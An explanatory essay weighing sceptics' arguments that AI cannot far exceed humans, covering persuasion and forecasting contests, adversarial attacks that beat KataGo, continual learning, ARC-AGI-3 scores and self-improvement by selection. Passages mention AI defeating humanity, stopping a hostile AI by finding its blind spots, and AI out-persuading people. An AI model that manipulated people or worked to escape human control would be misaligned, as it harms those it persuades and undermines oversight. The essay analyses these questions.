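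His essay draws on *The Myth of Superhuman AI*, in which the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes five objections. He says that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds with a 2017 spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. It may be hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Kelly also says that neither humans nor AIs have general-purpose minds, but the example of the twenty narrow programs makes this irrelevant. He expects cost to limit the imitation of human thought, but an imitation only has to cost less than a worker's wage to take their job. He is right that intelligence is only one factor in progress, as Grace's figures on IQ and income suggest. This is a reason to compare overall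 advantage, but it doesn't limit what an AI could do.

Kelly's remaining objection is that the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite. Arbital replies that a finite limit need not be a small one, just as a supernova is not infinitely hot but is still too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

### Problems that get harder faster than they get bigger

Sceptics can find a more concrete limit in computational complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. Suppose each extra stop doubles the time a program takes to find the shortest delivery route. A computer a million times faster could then handle only about 20 more stops in the same time. The technologist Ramez Naam makes this kind of argument about chemistry. Simulating molecules is still hard, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when chemists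 began doing it in the 1950s.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* breaks the argument into four steps, each of which he thinks is questionable or false. The steps are that most tasks that matter are hard in this technical sense, that even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, that slightly larger problems bring slightly greater rewards, and that slightly greater rewards never amount to much.

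The most discouraging results in complexity theory concern finding exact answers in the worst case, but most users are content with a good answer in a typical case. By 2007, programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 of the world's towns and cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. The theory also leaves out how fast a particular machine runs, so two solvers' running times can grow equally steeply with the size of the problem while one solver is a thousand times faster than the other. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, says that robots wouldn't need perfect methods to defeat humanity, because "they'd merely need to be smarter than us".

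Small improvements can also bring large rewards. A haulier with £100 million in revenue and £97 million in costs, of which £50 million goes on driving, makes £3 million in profit. Software that shortens its routes by 2% would save about £1 million and raise that profit by a third. If the haulier used the saving to cut its prices, its rivals could match them only by giving up much of their own profit.

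Naam applies his argument to self-improvement as well. He calculates that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design an AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. He adds that animals faced diminishing returns too. A human has 113 times as many neurons as a cat and probably isn't 113 times as clever, but humans still took over the planet. Complexity theory shows that no one can be omnipotent, but that doesn't mean humans are hard to beat.

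### Errors that nobody can avoid

Chaos spoils both human and AI forecasts, so it gives humans no advantage. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But an AI could make itself less dependent on forecasts. Gwern cites the physicist Freeman Dyson, who attributed to John von Neumann the ambition to predict whatever is stable and control whatever is not. For example, a farmer who builds an irrigation system has less need to know when it will rain.

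In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines have left humans far behind at chess, but they expect this to happen in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In other tasks, they say, much of the error is irreducible because the events themselves are partly random, and humans are already close to that limit. Their claim is harder to answer because it includes this missing premise. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when the forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools.

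The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the idea of irreducible error precise. It is the squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Let $p$ be the chance of an event given all the information that anyone could obtain, and let $q$ be the forecaster's probability. The average score is then

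$$\mathrm{E}\big[(q-X)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

where $X$ is the outcome. The term $p(1-p)$ is irreducible, and $(q-p)^2$ is the error that a better forecaster could avoid. If the chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, and one who says 60% averages 0.22. Almost all the error of the weaker forecaster is then irreducible, just as Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. But nobody knows $p$ for an election, so nobody can divide a human's score into the two terms. The only way to find out whether humans have reached the floor is to see whether someone beats them.

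AI Futures Project agrees that irreducible error exists but sees no reason to place it at the human level. It suggests that people looking for the limit of forecasting would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980 and, in 2010, to superforecasters, the small group of people whose predictions are consistently the most accurate. Hindustan Times describes research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that humans had stalled at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins when the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. These examples show that an apparent limit can be wrong, but they don't show that it is wrong in forecasting or persuasion.

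### A contest in persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the claim about persuasion. The researchers, most of them at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

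The team set the humans up to perform well. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on full pay, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
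|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, later | A further eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

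The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The best individual human's estimated effect was four points below the AI's average.

An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

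Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that humans are slow but thought speed was irrelevant in most areas. Speed seems to have decided this contest. The result doesn't refute their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, however, because participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a policy. The fourth experiment came closer to testing that prediction. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test of this kind, which used a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. The experiment did not involve acts such as handing over a password or voting against one's own interests.

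The effects also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, so a friend, a doctor or a salesman talking in person might do better. The study shows that skilled humans are not near the limit of persuasion by text chat. It doesn't show where that limit is, since a future AI might beat this one as easily as this one beat the debaters.

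### A contest in forecasting

In forecasting, humans held their lead until recently. Metaculus, a platform where people compete to predict events, ran quarterly contests between bots and professional forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, the professionals won all four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025, and in three of them the margin was larger than chance could easily explain. In February, Metaculus (2026) still rated its professionals ahead of AI but projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027.

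On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as what Brent crude would cost and whether any American state would restrict the building of data centres. According to Hindustan Times, the most points went to those whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest. This rule probably favours a bot that reads the news all night. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winner in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing and data. It beat bots from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

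A tournament win is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and the questions covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the startups, calls such results more like exhibitions than stringent head-to-head contests. A more careful comparison, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, found the best AIs level with superforecasters and did not claim that they were ahead. For one leading system, Cassi AI, the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are quite compatible with equal accuracy.

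It is disputed whether AIs have even matched human superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AIs may be copying the prediction-market prices that the benchmark shows them. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a related problem. By August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, including superforecasters and AIs, and none had beaten the market price by more than luck could explain.

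That finding is the best support for Narayanan and Kapoor. If neither kind of forecaster can improve on the price, the price may already contain nearly everything knowable about those questions. Or the test may be too weak to detect a small edge. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 in early 2026, compared with 0.059 for the best AI. The irreducible error on those questions is presumably no higher than 0.039, but it could be 0.038 or 0.01. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that substantial room remains. Some of that room may be in questions like "if this party wins, will the stock market crash?", where experts believe top superforecasters still lead, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

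So the prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams has survived, though with much less margin than in 2025. But AI can outcompete those teams by matching their accuracy at a much lower price. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week to produce it, while FutureSearch, one of the startups, needs ten minutes and a few dollars. At equal accuracy, most customers will buy the cheaper forecast. FutureSearch employs a superforecaster, and a co-founder told Hürriyet Daily News (*Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that this employee knows his job isn't secure.

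### What a small edge is worth

Suppose that headroom in forecasting really is tiny, and that the best possible forecaster is right 52% of the time on bets where everyone else is right 50% of the time. At even odds, a winning bet returns the stake plus the same amount again. The Kelly rule (which comes from the engineer John Kelly, not Kevin Kelly) gives the share of capital to stake for the fastest long-run growth. At even odds it is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing:

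$$f = 0.52 - 0.48 = 0.04$$

Each win then multiplies the forecaster's capital by 1.04, and each loss multiplies it by 0.96. A typical run of 1,000 bets has 520 wins and 480 losses, so capital grows by a factor of

$$1.04^{520} \times 0.96^{480} \approx 2.2$$

A rival who stakes the same 4% but wins only half the time typically ends with 45% of the starting capital. Although both started with the same amount, one now has about five times as much money as the other because of two extra wins in every hundred bets.

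Luck still matters a good deal over 1,000 bets, and roughly one in four forecasters with this edge would lose money. After 10,000 bets, typical growth is nearly 3,000-fold, and only about one in forty would have lost money. A program that can bet in many markets at once reaches 10,000 bets much sooner than a person can.

The calculation assumes that someone will keep taking the other side at even odds. In practice, the losers run out of money or stop playing, and large bets move the price. One developer at Preseen, another of the startups, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck surely contributed. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September, which may be a better guide to what a typical good bot earns.

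In games, a player's advantage also adds up over a match. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 with Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, rated 3358. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If no games were drawn, its chance of winning a five-game match would be about 99.8%. Yet Komodo was far from perfect, and later programs overtook it.

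### Superhuman at Go but not optimal

Go programs are an even clearer case of machines that beat every human without approaching optimal play. After AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, they improved so much that Gwern reports a human partner no longer added anything to their play by 2018. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for domains like chess, where they accept that a human working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it.

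In 2022 a team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Although it did not play especially good Go, it won by luring KataGo into building a ring around a group of the program's stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to escape. Humans could learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, won 14 games out of 15 against a top program without a computer's help during play.

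These losses prove that KataGo was not optimal. The usual scoring gives White an extra half-point that rules out draws, so one colour has a winning strategy. An optimal player would win every game with that colour, so an opponent who alternated colours could win at most half the games.

In 2024 several of the same researchers tried to close the gap in three ways. They trained KataGo on examples of the trick, trained it against a succession of new attackers, and replaced the type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. These results don't settle how well later networks would hold up, but they show that gaps can survive deliberate attempts at repair, even when the game has fixed rules and the program can practise without limit.

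How much such gaps help humans depends on whether an opponent is looking for them. A professional who plays KataGo in the ordinary way still loses. An insurer's program can answer honest customers better than the staff do, yet pay out on any claim that contains a certain odd phrase. The staff lose their jobs to it unless fraudsters discover the phrase, in which case they may get them back. People trying to stop a hostile AI would, like the fraudsters, have to find a mistake it reliably makes. KataGo's attackers could play it as many times as they liked and used another AI to do the searching.

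## How AI systems and humans cope with new situations

The same trick worked against KataGo in game after game because playing did not change its network. A professional who had lost stones that way would probably have watched for it next time. People often mean this sort of difference when they say that humans adapt better than machines, but adapting can mean several things, and the comparison has a different result for each.

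Suppose a flood brings the insurer a kind of claim that nobody there has seen before. A clerk solves an unfamiliar problem by working out how to settle the first one. A month later she settles a similar claim in half the time because she has retained what she learned. Meanwhile the insurer adapts as an organisation by hiring surveyors, rewriting its policies and raising its prices near rivers. Societies adapt on a larger scale when they stop building on flood plains. An AI might settle the first claim faster than the clerk but retain nothing from it, so it would have to work out the method again the next day.

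### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking account of its priors (what it knew beforehand), its experience (how much practice it had) and how much the test differs from the practice. He objects to judging a system by its skill, because a developer can produce skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. If two people who know equally little about a card game practise it for an hour, the one who then plays better is the more intelligent by this measure.

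Chollet calls the last of these factors generalisation difficulty and defines it as

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

Sol is the shortest program that does well enough in the test, and TrainSol is the shortest program that would have scored perfectly during practice. $H(\text{Sol})$ is the length of the shortest description of Sol, and $H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})$ is the length of the shortest program that turns TrainSol into Sol. If Sol takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch but only 200 bits to write as an edit of TrainSol, the difficulty is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the practice covered everything in the test, the difficulty is zero. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so real tests only approximate the definition.

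The formula requires a program that does well enough, and Chollet explains that people usually want sufficient performance with few resources rather than the best performance whatever resources it takes. He also sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper bound. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest route. How well they adapt to a new problem depends on how closely it resembles the ones their ancestors faced.

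*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is only learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiency is one sign of it. For the clerk's employer, a more serious gap is that Chollet's formal measure assumes that a system starts every task with a blank memory. He notes that it could be extended to lifelong learning, but it currently covers only how well a system solves unfamiliar problems, and not whether the system improves over time.

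### How a current AI system learns something new

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Ordinary use doesn't change them, so the quickest way to teach the model something is to put it in the context, the text the model reads before it answers. For example, an insurer can paste in three settled flood claims, and the model can follow their pattern when it handles a fourth. But the model doesn't retain the lesson after the conversation ends, and the context has a maximum length.

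Accuracy can also fall before the context is full. On GraphWalks, a test of how well models handle long texts, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.2% on inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens (fragments of words), while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.8%. These are Google's own figures, reported in ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か*. Hindustan Times gives scores of 99.7%, 98.7% and 90.6% for the same models but doesn't state the length of the inputs. Those inputs were probably shorter, which would mean that all three models lose accuracy as the text grows.

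External memory lasts longer. A system can write notes, files or programs and read them later. While playing a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, and it checked their predictions against what it saw. Other systems can use such notes too. This is a form of horizontal transfer, in which working code or knowledge passes between existing systems rather than from parent to offspring. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google's small Gemini 3.7 Flash played 25 puzzle games using manuals that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had written. It scored 96.4, slightly above the 95.4 that Bedi gives as the human baseline.

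Bedi's company, Agno, sells software for building agents. Its scoreboard lists no run in which Gemini played without the manuals, so the experiment doesn't show how much they helped. The games were also the ones the manuals described. Notes don't always help. According to Agno, GPT-5.6 scored 96.2 without earlier notes, and 100, 94.8 and 100 in three runs with them. To benefit from notes, a system has to record what will matter, find it again and notice when it is out of date.

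Developers can also change the weights. In test-time training, a system adjusts its weights on a puzzle's few worked examples just before it answers. This technique scored 53.5% in a 2024 competition on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. In 2025 a team from NVIDIA combined it with artificially generated puzzles and won a contest on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with 24%, using a fairly small model. Large general models have since done much better on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% for that model.

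Changing a model's weights can damage what it has already learned, because the same weights serve many tasks. For example, a tiny model might estimate postage by adding one number for the parcel and another for sending it abroad. Both numbers are 5, so it correctly estimates £10 for a parcel abroad. Domestic postage then rises to £7, while foreign postage stays at £10. If the developer trains the model only on domestic parcels, the first number rises to 7 and the model wrongly predicts £12 for parcels abroad. Training on both kinds of parcel would have led to 7 and 3, which gets both prices right. The model had enough capacity for both prices, but lost the foreign one because the new training data left it out.

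Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and those who work on continual learning try to build systems that keep learning from new experience without it. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but this takes more computing and they have to keep the examples. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small adapter beside them, which protects the old skills, but somebody then has to decide when to use which adapter. After either kind of update, a careful company will test the whole model again. So although a model can solve a new kind of claim in a minute, adding the solution to the model may take weeks.

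Once a company has retrained a model, it can give the new weights to every copy the same day. Humans can't copy skills this way, so each new surgeon has to learn surgery from the beginning. The drawback is that all the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clerks, each with an independent 1% chance of misreading a new rule. About ten will misread it, and their colleagues can correct them. If the insurer instead uses 1,000 copies of one model, there may be a 1% chance that they all misread the rule and a 99% chance that none do. The average number of errors is the same, but the insurer could survive ten errors much more easily than 1,000 at once.

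### How people adapt

A person learns while working, without separate periods of training and use. The clerk forms a memory of the flood claim as she handles it, and she rarely loses the ability to settle a car claim as a result. But she learns slowly, and the company will lose most of what she knows when she leaves.

Humans make up for this with cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones learned. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, although the Yandruwandha people lived there. They had eaten nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it as the Yandruwandha did. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they had only weeks to learn what their hosts had learned over generations. Chollet grants that people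 who pool their efforts or use outside resources can solve a wider range of problems than an individual can, though he thinks the gain is gradual. Language models acquire much of this accumulated knowledge by training on what people have written.

Institutions let people change what they do together, and their speed depends little on how fast anyone thinks. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after the company tested it on thousands of people. An AI that designed the same vaccine in a minute would have saved a couple of days out of eleven months, unless it could also shorten the trials or persuade regulators to waive them.

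People can also adapt by using AI, so the competition an AI faces can improve too. If an AI learns to settle flood claims, the clerk can ask it how, and the AI then has to compete with a clerk who uses AI. Grace made the same point about artists who use image generators. Using AI protects the clerk as long as she adds something, for instance by noticing that a customer is lying. A company or country that adapts through AI also depends on its supplier, and may find it harder to adapt if the supplier withdraws the AI.

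### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a test of how efficiently AI systems learn in unfamiliar surroundings. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test's 135 games, in which a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the controls do or how to win.

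The designers left out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They relied on ideas that psychologists think are innate or nearly so, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules that the player has discovered. The foundation published only 25 of the games and made the 110 private ones harder and different, so that training on the published ones wouldn't be enough.

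An AI's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the AI takes, and $h$ is the median number taken by people who finished the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as that median scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Scores are capped slightly above 100%, an unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time an AI spends thinking between moves doesn't affect its score.

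The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that someone in a small group can solve each one. It tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level at the first attempt. Most individuals did much worse. The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. If ten people each had an independent 42% chance of winning a game, the chance that at least one would win is $1 - 0.58^{10}$, or 99.6%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% under the rules for AI.

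AI systems began far below that. The best at release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In a game with six levels, a model could get about that score by finishing only the first level and taking three times as many actions as a person to do it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, when the foundation still compared AIs with the second-best human player instead of the median one.

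The next models hardly improved. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto gave scores of 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and guessed that AI might master the test by the end of the year. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own methods of managing memory.

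### How much of the score was memory

Every model plays through a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. After each move, the standard harness keeps the notes the model chose to write and discards its hidden reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore working out the game again every turn, with a record of its moves but not of the plans behind them. In long games it also lost the record of its oldest moves, because the harness dropped the earliest text once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

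OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the hidden reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old text instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The foundation then tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which allows such features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on private games for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

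| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The weights were the same in both columns, so the gap comes from what the model could retain between moves. More reasoning effort helped Astra a lot when its memory was poor, presumably because it could reconstruct what it had lost and write better notes, but made almost no difference when its memory was good. With no reasoning effort, when there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Keeping a usable history of the game may therefore have mattered at least as much as keeping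 the reasoning.

Which score to use depends on the comparison. The foundation prefers the standard harness for comparing models with each other, because all of them then play under the same conditions, and it thinks a future general AI should manage with notes alone. For a comparison with humans, the adapter seems fairer, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the games, and it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In such cases the researchers do much of the adapting.

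With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AIs to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to win, but in these games Astra needed less. This is the strongest evidence so far that an AI can match human sample efficiency, meaning that it can learn from as little experience as a person. But the action count covers only experience within the game. Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the human players had spent decades handling real objects.

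Some of that training may have involved similar games. The foundation believes that developers' models had learned the two earlier versions of its test, because Gemini 3 used their colour numbering without being told it. Opus 5 may have trained on similar games too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern is consistent with training on that genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The same may be true of Astra, which also came out after the format was public.

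*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. However, Astra won on games chosen to suit human strengths. The foundation removed games that were too hard for people but did not do the same for AI, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, cites findings that people and AI find different tasks difficult.

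### Where each side leads

AI with a decent memory now solves unfamiliar problems better than the typical person in small digital worlds with fixed rules, but it still costs more. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each win. Allowing for failed attempts at the rate on the public games, that is roughly $35 per win. Outside such worlds the comparison is still open. The games change only when the player acts and behave the same way every time, and the foundation says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A flood claim, by contrast, involves customers who lie, damage that nobody photographed and laws that may change before the case closes.

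A single AI is worse than a single person at retaining what it has learned. Astra finished its games with the same weights it started with, and whatever it had discovered survived only in notes and logs. A day's work changes the clerk without anyone having to retrain her. AI is better at passing a lesson on, because one update reaches every copy, but developers still choose most of the lessons and decide when to update. Monthly updates would be enough for an insurer if new kinds of claim arrive less often than that, but the same delay could be disastrous in a fast-moving crisis. Memory files already narrow the gap with humans in retaining lessons, and systems that modify themselves might close it.

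Nobody can yet compare how well AI and humans change whole organisations or societies. No society of AI systems supports itself, and every company that has reorganised around AI has done so with people in charge, so its success is also a human adaptation. Thinking faster would speed up some of this work, but factories would still take time to build, and drug trials would still have to last long enough to show whether patients recover.

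These tests also reveal little about a decentralised population of AIs, because each run of ARC-AGI-3 puts one model in one game, with no variants to choose among and no other player to learn from. The public game bp35 shows how much that could matter. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on it with or without the Duke harness, and a thousand identical copies would probably have failed too. Twelve of the 14 people who tried it also failed, but the two who won could have taught the others how.

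## How AI improves itself by design and by selection

The two people who won bp35 could have taught the others because they knew roughly what they had done. A group can also improve by selection, without anybody knowing why. Suppose a thousand programs with slightly different code play the game. If the operator deletes the losers and copies the winners, the next thousand will probably play better. In improvement by design, somebody works out in advance which change should help and then makes it.

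A company can improve a program by design or by selection. An insurer's engineers can read the letters that its program answered badly, find the faulty instruction and rewrite it. Or they can make 100 altered copies of the program, test them all and keep the best. Many systems that now improve code combine the two, using a language model to design changes and a test to select among them.

### What sets the pace of selection

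Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential, $S$, is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds that of the whole population. The heritability, $h^2$, is the proportion of that difference passed to their offspring. The response, $R$, is the resulting gain in the next generation's average.

Suppose the sheep in a flock grow an average of 5 kg of wool a year, and the farmer breeds only from sheep that average 6 kg. If the heritability is 0.4, their lambs will average 5.4 kg as adults. The other 0.6 kg of the parents' 1 kg advantage came from good pasture, luck and other things that lambs don't inherit. If a generation takes three years, the flock's average yield rises by about 0.13 kg a year.

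A generation of programs can last an hour, and a copy inherits all of its parent's code. But the equivalent of heritability can still be well below 1, because test scores depend partly on luck. Suppose the scores of 100 altered copies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4 points. The best copy will typically score about 10 points above the average. If only 60% of the variation reflects real differences in the code, that copy will typically beat the average by about 6 points on a new test.

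Making more altered copies raises the best score slowly. The best of ten would typically score 6 points above the average and the best of 1,000 would score 13 points above it, so each tenfold increase in testing adds only 3 or 4 points, even before allowing for luck. The quality of the alterations matters more, since most random changes to a working program damage it. If the alterations do no harm on average, the best of ten is 6 points better than the original, but if the average altered copy is 5 points worse, the gain is only 1 point.

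The equation also leaves out horizontal transfer. Suppose one line of programs has a better search tool and another is better at checking its answers. An operator can copy the search tool into the other program within a second, if the two pieces of code work together. A sheep farmer can cross two lines, but has to wait for the lambs to be born. Lenski's bacteria can't combine improvements from separate lines, so one improvement is usually lost when the other line takes over.

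### The case for engineers

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* uses the same arithmetic as the earlier calculation of odds to show how slow natural selection is. A gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or about 19,000 years for humans. Most such genes die out by chance first, because the probability of spreading from a single carrier is only about twice the gene's advantage, or 6%.

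Parts that depend on each other take even longer to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that also carry gene A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. In practice, A has to become common before selection can do much to spread B. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. She can build one part in anticipation of another, learn from a single test and go straight to the part that failed. She can also post her code online for others to use, whereas foxes can't use the better venom that snakes evolve.

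Ellen, a proponent of substrate-needs convergence, accepts that evolution by random mutation is crude and slow, but thinks it is a poor guide to how machines would evolve. An advanced AI's code would change mainly through the AI's own learning and computation, so the variants would not be random. They could also spread across the planet within seconds, without waiting for parents to produce offspring.

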